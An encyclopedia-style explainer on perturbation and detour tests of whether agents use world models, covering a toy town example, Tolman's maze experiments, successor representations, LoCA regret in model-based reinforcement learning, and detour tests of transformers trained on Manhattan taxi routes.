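# Perturbation and detour tests: do an agent's plans survive changes in its environment?

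## What does changing an agent's surroundings test?

A perturbation test is an experiment on something that makes decisions, such as a rat, a person, a game-playing program or a language model. The experimenter changes the subject's surroundings or pushes it off course, then watches whether it still reaches its goal. In a detour test, the experimenter blocks the usual route and leaves a longer one open. Psychologists have run such tests since Edward Tolman's work with rats in mazes. Artificial intelligence researchers now use them to find out whether a system uses an internal model of its world or repeats what has worked before.

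### Three agents in a small town

An example town has six junctions. Four of them, A, B, C and G, lie one block apart along a high street, in that order from west to east. A back street leaves the high street at B and goes one block north to D, two blocks east to E, and one block south to G. There are no other streets. Every trip starts at A and should end at G.

Three agents make the trip. The route replayer has memorised three moves (east, east, east) and makes them in order. The greedy walker remembers nothing; at each junction it moves to the reachable neighbouring junction with the shortest straight-line distance to G. The map searcher has a list of all the streets and their lengths, computes the shortest route from wherever it is, and follows it. If it runs into a barrier, it removes that street from the list and computes a new route.

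When every street is open, all three agents walk A, B, C, G. Their records would be identical even after a thousand trips, so these trips cannot show which agent is which.

If the street between B and C is closed, the route replayer reaches B, tries to go east and gets stuck. The greedy walker, at B, compares A (three blocks from G) with D (about 2.2 blocks from G) and turns north to D. From there it goes to E and then to G. The map searcher takes the same streets. This detour shows that the route replayer was following a memorised route, but an observer still can't tell the greedy walker from the map searcher.

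Suppose we reopen that street and close the one between C and G. The route replayer stops at C. The greedy walker also reaches C, finds a dead end and goes back to B. The nearest junction to the goal is still C, so it shuttles between the two forever. The map searcher returns to B once, turns north and arrives after seven blocks. To escape, an agent has to reject the junction that looks best because the street beyond it is closed, and the greedy walker never considers anything beyond the next junction.

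Both of the weaker agents have real counterparts. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games for testing learning programs, originally ran each game the same way every time. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes a program called the Brute, which stores the sequences of moves it has tried and follows the best one. It beat both established learning methods in the comparison on two of five games. In Asterix, it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a neural network that learns to respond to what is on the screen. The experimenters then made the console ignore the player's new move a quarter of the time and repeat the previous one. The Brute's score fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

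The greedy walker resembles what biologists call vector navigation, in which an animal tracks the direction and distance to its goal and heads straight for it. In *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments*, Edvardsen, Bicanski and Burgess (2019) built a computer model of the mammalian brain's navigation system. Their simulated animal could slide along an obstacle slanted across its path, because this still brought it closer to the goal. It got stuck in front of a concave obstacle and had to use a stored graph of the places it had visited to get out.

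### The basic terms

In this field, an agent is anything that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. An LLM agent is a large language model that acts in steps and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. A policy is the rule, hand-written or learned, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent chooses before carrying it out. The greedy walker follows a policy without ever making a plan, and the route replayer has one plan that it cannot replace. Replanning means choosing a new course of action after the old one has become impossible or a worse choice.

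A world model is information inside an agent about what states exist and which action leads from one to another, which the agent can use to predict or choose. The map searcher's list of streets is a very simple one. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, the psychologists Chrastil and Warren (2014) make a similar distinction in people between route knowledge, a series of turns tied to recognisable places, and graph knowledge, a network of places and the paths that join them. Their volunteers explored a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes and then had to walk from one object to another. On 40% of trials, a barrier blocked a shortest path. On 90.1% of the successful detours, volunteers took a path they had never walked while exploring, which route knowledge alone would not allow.

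Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a neural network was trained on and those it is tested on. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact about the world, such as the agent's current junction, from the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use causal intervention, which means editing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes as their hypothesis predicts. Suppose a model at B has an internal code for B, and researchers replace it with the code for E. If the model uses that code to choose its direction, it should now try to go south, although no street runs south from B. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) made edits of this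 kind to a model trained on taxi routes.

### Kinds of perturbation

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) divides the changes an experimenter can make into changes to an environment's dynamics (what actions do and what events follow) and changes to its scenarios (the starting states and the measure of success). A more detailed list is more useful for detour tests.

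Closing a street changes the connections. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark for LLM agents that chain software tools together, makes the same kind of change by disabling some of the tool sequences that would solve a task and leaving others working. Changing the rules alters what an action requires or brings about. In *NovGrid* (2022), a grid world for such experiments, a door that used to open with one key now needs two. Changing the goal would mean sending the agents to E instead of G. Tools can also break or return false results. Names can change without changing what they refer to. If someone relabels the six junctions, an agent that works from the structure of the town should do as well as before.

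Changing an agent's starting position leaves the rest of its world intact. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* (Jeffery, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in migratory birds. When researchers carry experienced migrants off course, the birds correct for it and head for their usual destination, while birds on their first migration keep to the same compass direction. The method has limits. In the Atari games, varying the start did little harm to programs like the Brute, because everything after the first moment still ran identically.

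Finally, the experimenter can leave the surroundings alone and override the agent's own move, as the sticky Atari console did.

Perturbations also differ in timing. If someone closes a street and tells the map searcher before it sets out, the searcher makes a single plan and follows it for five blocks, which tests only planning. A test of replanning has to introduce the change after the agent has started following a plan. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for LLM agents by tying a fault to a group of interchangeable tools and triggering it when the agent first calls any of them, so that no agent avoids the fault by luck. Some of the faults are permanent, and others disappear on a second try. The difference matters because an agent can get past a temporary fault just by retrying.

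An agent may learn of a change from the experimenter (an announced change) or have to notice it from the results of its own actions (a discovered change). *Solving the detour problem in navigation* (Spiers and Gilbert, 2015) divides the response to a blocked path into detecting the change, inhibiting the current plan and selecting another course. In one brain-imaging study it reviews, London taxi drivers navigating a simulated city did not always replan as soon as they noticed something was wrong. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how much announcing a change helps LLM agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Stating the change in the instructions recovered, on average, 71.7% of the success the agents had lost when they had to discover it. This gain may not come from easier detection alone, because the announcement also tells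 the agent what is wrong and lets it plan around the change from the start.

A change also has to matter to the agent under test. Spiers and Gilbert note that a new coat of paint on a familiar bridge is surprising but leaves the route usable, whereas a collapse makes it unusable. Singh and colleagues point out that an arbitrary change to a computer system may likewise leave the original solution working, or may make the task impossible, so they keep only changes under which the original solution fails and some adapted solution works. Whether a change matters also depends on the agent. *NovelGym* (2024), another test environment, notes that flipping a layout disrupts an agent that assumes a fixed floor plan but may not affect one that steers by laser range-finder. Molineaux and colleagues object to defining novelty by the agent's experience, because two agents with different histories could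 then never face the same test. The two positions are compatible in practice, because an experimenter can specify the change by its effect on the environment and then check separately that it invalidates the route each agent was using.

The recovery rate is the share of tasks solved in the unchanged environment that the agent still solves after the change. On its own, it mixes the effect of invalidating the agent's plan with the effect of any disturbance, so a careful test adds a matched control, which is a change of equal size and difficulty that leaves the original plan valid. One study in Spiers and Gilbert's review comes close to this, because fences moved on every journey of interest but only some of the moves blocked the way. Comparisons without a matched control can mislead. In Chrastil and Warren's maze, volunteers succeeded more often on detour trials (59.8%) than on direct trials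 (53.3%), but they had fifteen extra seconds on the detour trials.

### Forced moves and blocked paths

Two different procedures are called detours. In a blocked-path detour, the experimenter removes a connection, so the old route no longer exists. In a forced-move detour, the experimenter replaces the agent's chosen move with another legal one and leaves the environment unchanged. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used forced moves on models trained on Manhattan taxi routes, always leaving some valid way to the destination.

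Suppose every street in the small town is open, and the experimenter sends each agent north to D just as it tries to go east from B. A correct map of the town is still correct, so the map searcher only has to register where it is and compute a route from there. The route replayer continues with its list, goes east to E, and stops one block short of the goal.

The difference is clearer with a fourth agent, which searches a map exactly as the map searcher does but cannot cross anything out. The results below assume that nobody tells the agents about the closures.

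| Agent | All streets open | B–C closed | C–G closed | All open, forced from B to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route replayer | arrives | stuck at B | stuck at C | stops at E |
| Greedy walker | arrives | arrives | shuttles between B and C | arrives |
| Searcher with a printed map | arrives | stuck at B | stuck at C | arrives |
| Searcher that amends its map | arrives | arrives | arrives | arrives |

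On both closures, the searcher with the printed map does no better than the route replayer. It knows the whole town but fails because it cannot update its map. A forced move distinguishes the two because the town stays the same, so the searcher can recover without updating its map. However, forced moves do not distinguish the searcher from the greedy walker, which has no map. An experimenter who uses only closures or only forced moves will therefore miss a difference between two agents that the other test would reveal.

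Forcing moves on a trained model can also create a large distribution shift, even when the street map is unchanged. A model trained only on efficient trips has seldom or never been far off course in training, and repeated forced moves can put it in that position.

### What a pass or a failure implies

An agent may be able to cope with a dead end without a world model. For example, the greedy walker could record each junction it visits in a notebook and prefer junctions it has not recorded. With C–G closed, it would go from A to B to C, back to B, and on through D and E to G. The map searcher walks the same seven blocks, but the walker set out with no map. One could answer that the notebook is the beginning of a map, or that a better test would tell the two agents apart. If the closure were announced at A, the map searcher would save two blocks, while the walker could not use the announcement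 because it does not know where C leads. Each improvement of this sort rules out a particular rival explanation, but it is harder to say whether enough of them together would leave a world model as the only one.

The opposite inference, from failure to the absence of a world model, is just as contested. Vafa and colleagues attribute their taxi models' failures under detours to incoherent world models. Beckmann and colleagues answer that behaviour "underdetermines the mechanisms" behind it. They argue that a navigation error can come from a bad representation of the environment, but also from losing track of one's position in a good one, misjudging which moves are legal, or choosing badly among the legal moves. The example of the searcher with the printed map lends them some support. One can object that a world model is defined as "available" for choosing, and a map is hardly available if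 the agent cannot use it off the usual route. Such a map is also of little use to a person who depends on the agent to arrive.

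## Which changes tell a memorised route from a map?

Perturbation and detour tests follow the pattern of experiments that came out of a dispute about how rats learn mazes. Most behaviourists of the 1920s held that an animal learns a chain of responses (left at this corner, right at the next) and that food at the end strengthens each link. Tolman thought the animal also learns the maze's layout and can use that knowledge to do things it has never done before. Both accounts predict the same run on an unchanged maze, so he and his colleagues changed the food, the open paths or the exits. These changes differ a good deal in what they can reveal.

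### Tolman's mazes

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett let rats explore a maze of T-junctions and did not put food at the end until the third or the seventh day. Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a larger version in 1930, with fourteen junctions and three groups of rats. One group found food at the end every day, one never did, and the third found it only from the eleventh day. Until then the third group wandered like the rats that never found food, but by the day after its first meal it ran the maze as well as the rats that had always found food there. Psychologists call learning that shows only once there is a reward latent learning. If food had to strengthen every turn, the third group should have needed many more days to catch up.

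What a rat learns in this way depends on how it explores. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats left the maze each day when they reached the place where food would later appear. Others explored for as long but left from wherever they were. The first group learned faster once there was food, but the second still did better than rats that had not explored at all. In a water tank with a hidden platform, rats that had first got to know a wrong location took longer than newcomers to find the right one, then quickly overtook them. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea of a neutral map, because a complete list of connections should be equally useful however the animal collected it.

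Latent learning experiments change the reward and keep the maze the same, but Tolman and Honzik's other 1930 experiment, published as *"Insight" in Rats*, changed the paths. Three paths led from the start to the food. Path 1 was the shortest, path 2 looped out to one side and rejoined path 1 before the food, and path 3 was the longest and avoided the stretch that the other two shared. The rats learned to prefer the shorter paths. When the experimenters blocked path 1 before the shared stretch, the rats went back and took path 2, as a rat with a ranked list of habits would. The experimenters then tested a barrier on the shared stretch, which closed both paths. A rat following its list of habits would still try path 2 next, but a rat that knew where the paths met should skip it. Most of the rats went straight to path 3.

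This is the same problem as the closure between C and G in the small town. It is a good test, but its one weakness is that the runways were raised and had no walls, so a rat at the barrier may have been able to see where path 2 came in.

In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish ran the best-known of these experiments, which is also the one that has held up worst. They trained 56 female rats to cross a round platform and follow a raised runway with several right-angled bends to a food reward. For the test they blocked the runway and opened eighteen new arms that fanned out from the platform. About a third of the rats took an arm that pointed almost exactly at the old location of the food, compared with the one in eighteen expected by chance. The result became standard evidence that rats have a mental map of their surroundings.

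*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis of the studies that followed, reports that the result replicates poorly and finds little evidence of shortcutting. It also describes a desk lamp that stood behind the reward, pointing towards the last stretch of the training path. The lamp was the only light in the room and, apart from the maze, the only obvious landmark. A rat that walked towards it would have chosen the correct arm without any map.

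*Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (2018) repeated the 1946 experiment with people in a virtual building. One group had a light beside the goal in both training and test, a second had only general lighting, and a third had the light moved for the test. Moving the light separates its direction from the direction of the goal, a control the original experiment lacked. The 2018 experiment did not produce short-cutting. According to *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a Korean review, psychology textbooks leave out the follow-up studies, so readers easily take the 1946 result as settled.

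Even a clean success in the sunburst maze would be weaker evidence for a map than Tolman wanted. *Rodent maze studies* (2024), a review that accepts the original finding, explains it by path integration, in which an animal works out where it is by keeping track of its own movements. That is enough for vector navigation, so the greedy walker would pass too. A barrier on a shared stretch of path is a stricter test, because knowing the direction of the goal doesn't help there.

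### Three ways to store a maze

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computing that studies how agents learn from rewards, shows more exactly what each change can reveal. The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on. There are at least three ways an agent can store the information it needs to calculate values.

The simplest is to store the values themselves. After moving from state *s* to state *s′*, the agent adjusts its number for *s*:

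V(s) ← V(s) + α [R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in *s*, α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ (at most 1) makes distant rewards count for less. The values learned this way are called cached values, and methods that rely on them are called model-free. The agent remembers how good each place is but not what makes it good.

Peter Dayan proposed an intermediate method in 1993, the successor representation. For each state, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other state afterwards, again with less weight on distant visits:

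M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ · I(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

The term I(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the agent is in *s′* at step *t* and 0 otherwise, and the expectation assumes that the agent keeps behaving as it does now. Rewards are stored separately, and the agent calculates the value of a state by multiplying each entry in its row of M by the matching reward and adding the results: V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′). The agent can learn M with the same kind of step-by-step update that trains cached values. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) therefore argues that choices that look like planning may come from quite simple mechanisms.

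The third method, model-based search, stores only where each single action leads and what reward is there. When the agent has to choose, it combines these steps into possible routes and compares their total rewards, so this method takes the most computation at that point.

A world of six rooms can separate the three methods. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a text puzzle, based on earlier experiments with people. From a lobby, one door leads to room 1, then room 3, then room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. The other leads to room 2, then room 4, then room 6, where the chest holds 50 dollars. With γ set to 1, an agent that has fully learned this world values room 1 at 10 and room 2 at 50, whichever method it uses, so it picks room 2.

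In a reward revaluation test, someone now puts 100 dollars in room 5. The agent starts in room 3 instead of the lobby, walks into room 5 and sees the money. It then starts in room 4 and finds 50 dollars in room 6, as before. If the agent uses cached values, the values of rooms 5 and 3 rise to 100. The value of room 1 stays at 10, because each update changes only the value of the state the agent has just left, and the agent has not walked from room 1 to room 3 since the money was added. Back in the lobby, it compares 10 with 50 and picks room 2.

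The successor representation does better. Its row for room 1 is still correct, with a 1 for each of rooms 1, 3 and 5 and a 0 for the rest. The reward list now has 100 for room 5, so the agent values room 1 at 100 and picks it. Search gets the same answer by following the steps from room 1 to room 3 to room 5.

In transition revaluation, the chests keep their original 10 and 50 dollars, but rooms 3 and 4 swap exits. The agent starts in room 3 and arrives in room 6, then starts in room 4 and arrives in room 5. Room 1 is now the right choice because it leads to the 50 dollars. The successor representation corrects its rows for rooms 3 and 4, which the agent has just been through. Its row for room 1 still predicts a visit to room 5, so the agent's estimate for room 1 stays at 10 dollars and it picks room 2. An agent that uses search plans with the two new steps and picks room 1.

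| Stored information | Room 5 comes to hold 100 dollars | Rooms 3 and 4 swap exits |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | room 1 = 10, room 2 = 50; picks room 2 (wrong) | room 1 = 10, room 2 = 50; picks room 2 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | room 1 = 100, room 2 = 50; picks room 1 (right) | room 1 = 10, room 2 = 50; picks room 2 (wrong) |
| Model-based search | room 1 = 100, room 2 = 50; picks room 1 (right) | room 1 = 50, room 2 = 10; picks room 1 (right) |

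The right response to both changes is to switch rooms, so an agent that switches after any change would get full marks. A matched control tests for this by raising the chest in room 5 to 30 dollars, which leaves room 2 as the better choice.

The agent must also see the change only locally. If it could walk the whole route from the lobby a few times, every method in the table would reach the right answer, and the test would measure only how fast each one learns. Rehearsal has a similar effect. An agent that stores its past moves and replays the step from room 1 to room 3 after the change will correct its number for room 1, even with cached values. The stored record that room 1 leads to room 3 is itself a small piece of a map, so it seems fairer to say that the test has detected a map than that the agent has cheated.

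Tolman's mazes fit the same scheme. Latent learning experiments change the reward, and a successor representation is enough to produce latent learning. In simulations by Menezes and colleagues, agents with a successor representation explored a maze for fifty unrewarded trials, then learned faster than agents new to the maze once a reward was added. They benefited most when their exploration had ended at the future reward site, much as Karn and Munn's rats did, because the stored predictions depend on how the agent moved while forming them. The barrier on the shared stretch changes the maze's connections. A rat that met it and relied only on stored predictions from the starting point would still expect path 2 to lead to food.

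A third kind of change, policy revaluation, alters only a reward, but the successor representation still fails to adapt to it. Suppose room 3 has a second door, leading to room 7, which was empty during training, so the agent always went on to room 5. Someone now puts 100 dollars in room 7 and lets the agent find it from room 3. The connections between rooms haven't changed, but the row for room 1 has a 0 for room 7 because the agent never used to go there, so the value of room 1 stays at 10. The successor representation stores a summary of the agent's old habits, so it goes wrong whenever the best behaviour further along the route changes.

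### What people and rats do

In the version for people, volunteers watch two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. The experimenters then swap either the rewards or the final pictures, and show the volunteers only the last two pictures of each sequence. Finally, the volunteers say which of the two opening pictures they prefer. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024), which models this task, notes that researchers have traditionally taken success after either change as a sign of model-based learning. The six-room calculation supports that conclusion only when the final pictures are swapped.

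Psychologists gave 58 people twenty such games each: eight with swapped rewards, eight with swapped connections and four in which nothing changed. People shifted their preference after both kinds of swap, but more after a swap of rewards. They also took longer to answer when the connections had changed. Their preferences did not shift reliably in the unchanged games, so forgetting cannot explain the shifts. People using only cached values would not have shifted after either swap, while people using only search would have shifted equally after both. People using only a successor representation would not have shifted when connections changed. A mixture of the successor representation and search fitted the data best.

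A second experiment tested whether people are just worse at learning new connections than new amounts of money. It added policy revaluation, where people only have to learn about amounts. The analysis included 88 people who had moved a figure through the rooms of a castle. The odds that someone changed their first move were about half as high after either a changed connection or policy revaluation as after a plain change of reward. Trouble with learning connections would not produce the drop after policy revaluation.

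This battery of changes is still in use. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) has people look for drinks in a virtual bar or for cash in a virtual apartment, with four paths through ten states, but each game yields only one decisive choice. *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* (2025) avoids this limitation with a task in which boats belong to islands, and search and the successor representation predict different choices trial by trial. People were more likely to go to an island after seeing one of its boats deliver a reward. Both strategies predict this on average, so only finer patterns in the choices can distinguish them.

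Tasks with a few pictures or rooms are much simpler than navigation. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) built a square arena from a 10 × 10 grid of removable sections. Removing sections left impassable gaps, and putting them back opened shortcuts. Nine rats looked for chocolate milk in the real arena, and 18 people looked for a hidden star in a virtual copy. The goal stayed in one place while the layout changed 25 times, with ten trials on each layout and 45 seconds per trial. Simulated agents using each of the three methods took the same tests.

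The agents with cached values lingered near the blocked route, and they reached the goal less and less often over the ten trials as the starting points required longer journeys. The searching agents reached it most often, and on the first trials of a new layout they did so more often than the people. The searching agents also came closest to the overall human success rate, but when de Cothi and colleagues compared individual moves, the successor representation best fit 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials.

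People did behave more like searchers in the first five trials on a new layout, and more like the successor representation in the last five. This fits the idea that they plan while a place is new and later rely on predictions that take less computation, though the later trials also had longer routes. The experiment does not contradict the six-room table, in which the successor representation fails when connections change. In the table, the agent never walks from the lobby after the change, whereas in the experiment everyone had ten trials on each layout. At first, the simulated agents with a successor representation made much the same mistakes as those with cached values, but they learned to avoid the dead ends within a few trials.

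### Agents that learn a model and still fail

Some artificial agents contain a world model by design. In deep model-based reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to predict what each action leads to, and the agent uses the predictions to plan or to practise. MuZero, the best-known example, learned Go, chess and dozens of Atari games this way. One would expect such an agent to pass a reward revaluation test easily.

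van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, devised a test to check. LoCA stands for local change adaptation. The environment has two end points on opposite sides, T1 and T2. In the first phase T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, and the agent trains until it has learned to head for T1 from most places. In the second phase T1 pays only 1. The agent now trains in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave, so it sees the new reward and nothing else. In the third phase it can go anywhere, and it should head for T2 from the very first step.

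At regular intervals during the third phase, the experimenters pause training and start the agent roughly midway between the end points. They record *f*, the fraction of runs that reach T2 within a time limit. The score adds up the shortfalls:

LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ

where Δ is the number of training steps between tests. If an agent is tested every 1,000 steps and scores 0, then 0.5, then 1 from there on, its regret is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500. An agent that works out the consequences of the new reward in advance scores 0.

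In a small grid, an agent with a full table of connections and thorough planning had a regret of 0, while Sarsa, a standard method with cached values, had a regret of about 14,900 steps. The planning agent's regret stayed at 0 when the experimenters cut its learning rate to a tenth, which made it more than ten times worse at learning the task from scratch. So the measure captures something other than quick learning, which the usual benchmarks reward.

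MuZero was tested on a version of Mountain Car, a classic task in which a cart with a weak engine has to get up a hill. Its regret was 2,240 steps at its best settings and 6,120 at its worst, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. MuZero had clearly carried over some of what it had learned, but its regret was still well above 0 on a simple task.

Part of the explanation is that many learned models encode the agent's old behaviour. van Seijen and colleagues compared grid agents whose models predicted one, two or five steps ahead. Predicting further ahead helped the agents learn the task from scratch, but their LoCA regret rose from about 1,700 steps with one-step models to 24,900 with two-step and 34,800 with five-step ones. A one-step prediction depends only on the action. A two-step prediction also depends on what the agent does next, and in the first phase, an agent that had stepped towards T2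 would usually turn back towards T1. A successor representation learned in that phase should have the same problem. Only a reward changes in LoCA, but the best move changes almost everywhere, so LoCA is closer to policy revaluation than to the simple change in the six rooms.

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test. They argued that the size of the regret means little once it is above 0, because almost any method can relearn when it is free to go everywhere, and good exploration or a good representation speeds up relearning. In the second phase of their version, the agent trains only near T1 but starts its test runs from anywhere. It passes if its average reward in that phase comes close to the best possible, and fails otherwise.

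The scores don't support a stronger conclusion than that, because two of their grid agents had a model and still failed, and both earned less in the second phase than Sarsa did. Sarsa kept going to T1 and collecting one point. The other two had learned enough about the change to stop going to T1 but not enough to go to T2, and mostly moved back and forth. One of them used a two-step model. The other had a sound one-step model but updated its values only for the state it was in, so its values outside the zone around T1 never reflected the change. Wan and colleagues believe a similar problem partly explains MuZero's result, since MuZero also computes its learning targets only for states it has visited.

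They then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn models from camera images, on a jointed arm that has to reach one of two targets. Both failed, and for a different reason. Such agents store past experience in a replay buffer and train their networks on random samples from it. If the buffer is large, it still holds thousands of records from when T1 gave a reward of 4, so the model keeps overestimating that reward. If the experimenters empty the buffer at the start of the second phase, the model learns the correct reward for T1 but loses what it had learned about everywhere else. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because training a neural network on one region tends to overwrite what it learned about the others.

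*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) offers a simple solution. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest memories when it is full, whereas this one deletes the oldest memories of the place where the agent is now. To identify states that count as the same place, a separate network learns from random exploration to give similar codes to states one action apart. When a new memory arrives, the program finds the stored ones with similar codes and, if there are already enough of them, deletes the oldest. As the agent spends time around T1, new memories therefore replace old memories of T1, while those of T2 remain in the buffer.

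With this change, PlaNet and DreamerV2 both came close to the best possible reward in the second phase, as did a neural-network version of Dyna, an older method that learns partly from simulated experience. On a small grid, the new buffer held about 25,600 memories. With an ordinary buffer that had room for 1.8 million, the agent scored nearly optimally for a while but not after the buffer lost the useful old memories, so an experimenter who tested it during that period would have recorded a pass.

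The earlier agents therefore had a model but failed to keep it up to date. It is less clear how far the repair extends. The arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks may also demand better planning. They also changed only rewards. If connections change, the codes that represent which states are neighbours go out of date as well, and the agent would have to keep relearning them. Closing a road has this effect. In the small town, closing the street between C and G increases the distance between them from one block to five.

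## What happened when a model trained on taxi rides was forced off its route?

A language model can learn about a place from written records of trips, without exploring it as an agent might explore a maze or a video game. Vafa and colleagues trained models this way on taxi routes in Manhattan, then repeatedly forced them off course. Other researchers have since reused the data and the tests to compare ways of training such models.

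### Learning Manhattan from directions

The map in this experiment has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each two-way street as two. A typical intersection has two exits. Each street has one of eight compass directions, and no intersection has two exits in the same direction, so a starting point and a list of directions define exactly one route.

New York's taxi records for early 2014 include pickup and drop-off points but not the routes between them, so the researchers generated routes for three training sets. The first set contains the shortest path between each pair of points. For the second, they made 50 versions of the map, lengthening the streets by random amounts to imitate traffic, and found the shortest paths on those. They call these noisy shortest paths. The third set doesn't use the taxi records and consists of random walks. Each walk starts at a random intersection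 and takes random legal turns for up to about a hundred moves, and the researchers treat the place where it stops as the destination.

Each training record lists the origin, the destination, the directions and an end marker. In the small town, a trip along the high street would read "A, G, east, east, east, end". The model learns to predict each item from everything before it. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, and it is trained on these records alone, without a map. The three training sets contain 2.9 million, 31 million and 91 million routes. For each set, the researchers kept the model that did best on new routes. That model had 89 million parameters for the shortest paths and 1.5 billion for each of the other two sets.

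By the usual measures, all three models had learned the city. On pairs of intersections that were not in the training data, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. Nearly 100% of each model's single moves were legal. Probes identified the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time.

### Overriding the model's moves

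The detour test starts with an origin and a destination that the model has not seen together. The model proposes its most likely next direction. With a fixed probability, the experimenters replace this with another legal direction, which the model sees when it proposes the next move. They only make replacements from which the taxi can still reach its destination in fewer than 100 moves. In the random version, they pick the replacement at random from the legal moves. In the adversarial version, they pick the legal move that the model rates least likely. A trip counts as valid if it follows real streets and ends at the destination.

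The table gives the percentage of valid trips for each probability of a replacement per move.

| Training routes | Replacement | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
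| Random walks | random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Random walks | adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The standard errors are as large as five percentage points, which implies about a hundred trips for each figure. Small differences, such as the one between 66% and 69%, could therefore easily be chance. The gap between the random-walk model and the other two is far too large to be chance.

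This is a forced-move test, and every street stays open. Press accounts described street closures instead. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa himself says that accuracy falls to 67% "if we close just 1 percent of the possible streets". PC Gamer's *New MIT study shows what you already knew about AI* repeated the quotation and wrote that the researchers had closed some streets. Closing 1% of the streets would remove about 98 of them for the whole trip, whereas in the actual test the experimenters had a 1% chance of overriding any given move. The difference matters because, as in the small town, a searcher with a printed map can recover from forced moves but gets stuck at closures.

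### How many trips met a detour?

A fall from 99% to 66% looks steep when the experimenters touch only one move in a hundred. To interpret it, one needs to know how many trips met a detour at all. Vafa and colleagues do not report this, but the training data allow an estimate. The shortest-path set contains 120,400,201 items in 2,932,675 records, or about 41 per record. Three of these are the origin, the destination and the end marker, which leaves about 38 moves. If test trips are about as long, the share that meets no detour at 1% per move is:

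(1 − 0.01)³⁸ ≈ 0.68

So roughly 68% of trips should have no detour, and 66% or 69% were valid. Since nearly all trips without a detour are valid, hardly any of the others can have been, so a single detour usually made the shortest-path model fail.

The estimate is rough, but its two main errors both understate the share of trips that meet no detour. Trips vary in length, which slightly raises that share, and a replacement changes nothing at an intersection with only one exit. Correcting either error would leave even fewer successes to explain. The small number of trips is a bigger problem. With about a hundred trips, the survival rate after a detour could be as high as a quarter and, by chance, not show in the results.

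With a 10% chance of a detour at each move, the same formula predicts that about 2% of trips avoid every detour, yet 6% to 8% were valid. Short trips probably account for most of the difference, since a 15-move trip has a 21% chance of avoiding them all.

The random-walk model, by contrast, completed all of its trips when each move had a 10% chance of a detour, or about four detours in a trip of 38 moves. Even when the experimenters replaced half of its moves with the ones it rated least likely, it completed 93% of its trips.

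The kind of route in the training data must matter a great deal, because size and amount of training alone don't explain why the random-walk model handled detours better. The noisy shortest-path model is just as large and had more training in total (five passes over 1.7 billion items, compared with one pass over 4.7 billion), yet it collapsed at the first detours.

There are two plausible reasons. Random walks take every exit from an intersection about equally often, so they give more complete information about the map. They also make detours familiar. In the small town, a shortest-path model's training data would include trips to D that turn north at B, but no trip from A to G that does so. If the model is forced north on the way to G, it has to continue a kind of route that never occurs in its training data. A random-walk model's training data includes many routes that wander away from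 their destinations and come back. Vafa and colleagues emphasize the first reason, but their detour test can't separate the two, because changing the training routes changes both how much the data reveals about the map and how much a detour differs from the data.

When each move has a 75% chance of being a forced detour, the trips are very strange even for the model trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues reran the adversarial test on 10,000 pairs of intersections and found that by the sixtieth move, the typical taxi was about 30 moves from its destination, with 40 left to reach it. The model stopped at the right place on 63.6% of these trips, chose a direction with no street on 25.6%, and stopped at the wrong place on 10.7%.

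### Telling one state from another

A model can be wrong about the map even if nearly every move it makes is legal. Vafa and colleagues show how this can happen with a variant of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and four in a row does not end the game. The only rule is that nobody may choose a full column, so the state of the game is just the number of discs in each column.

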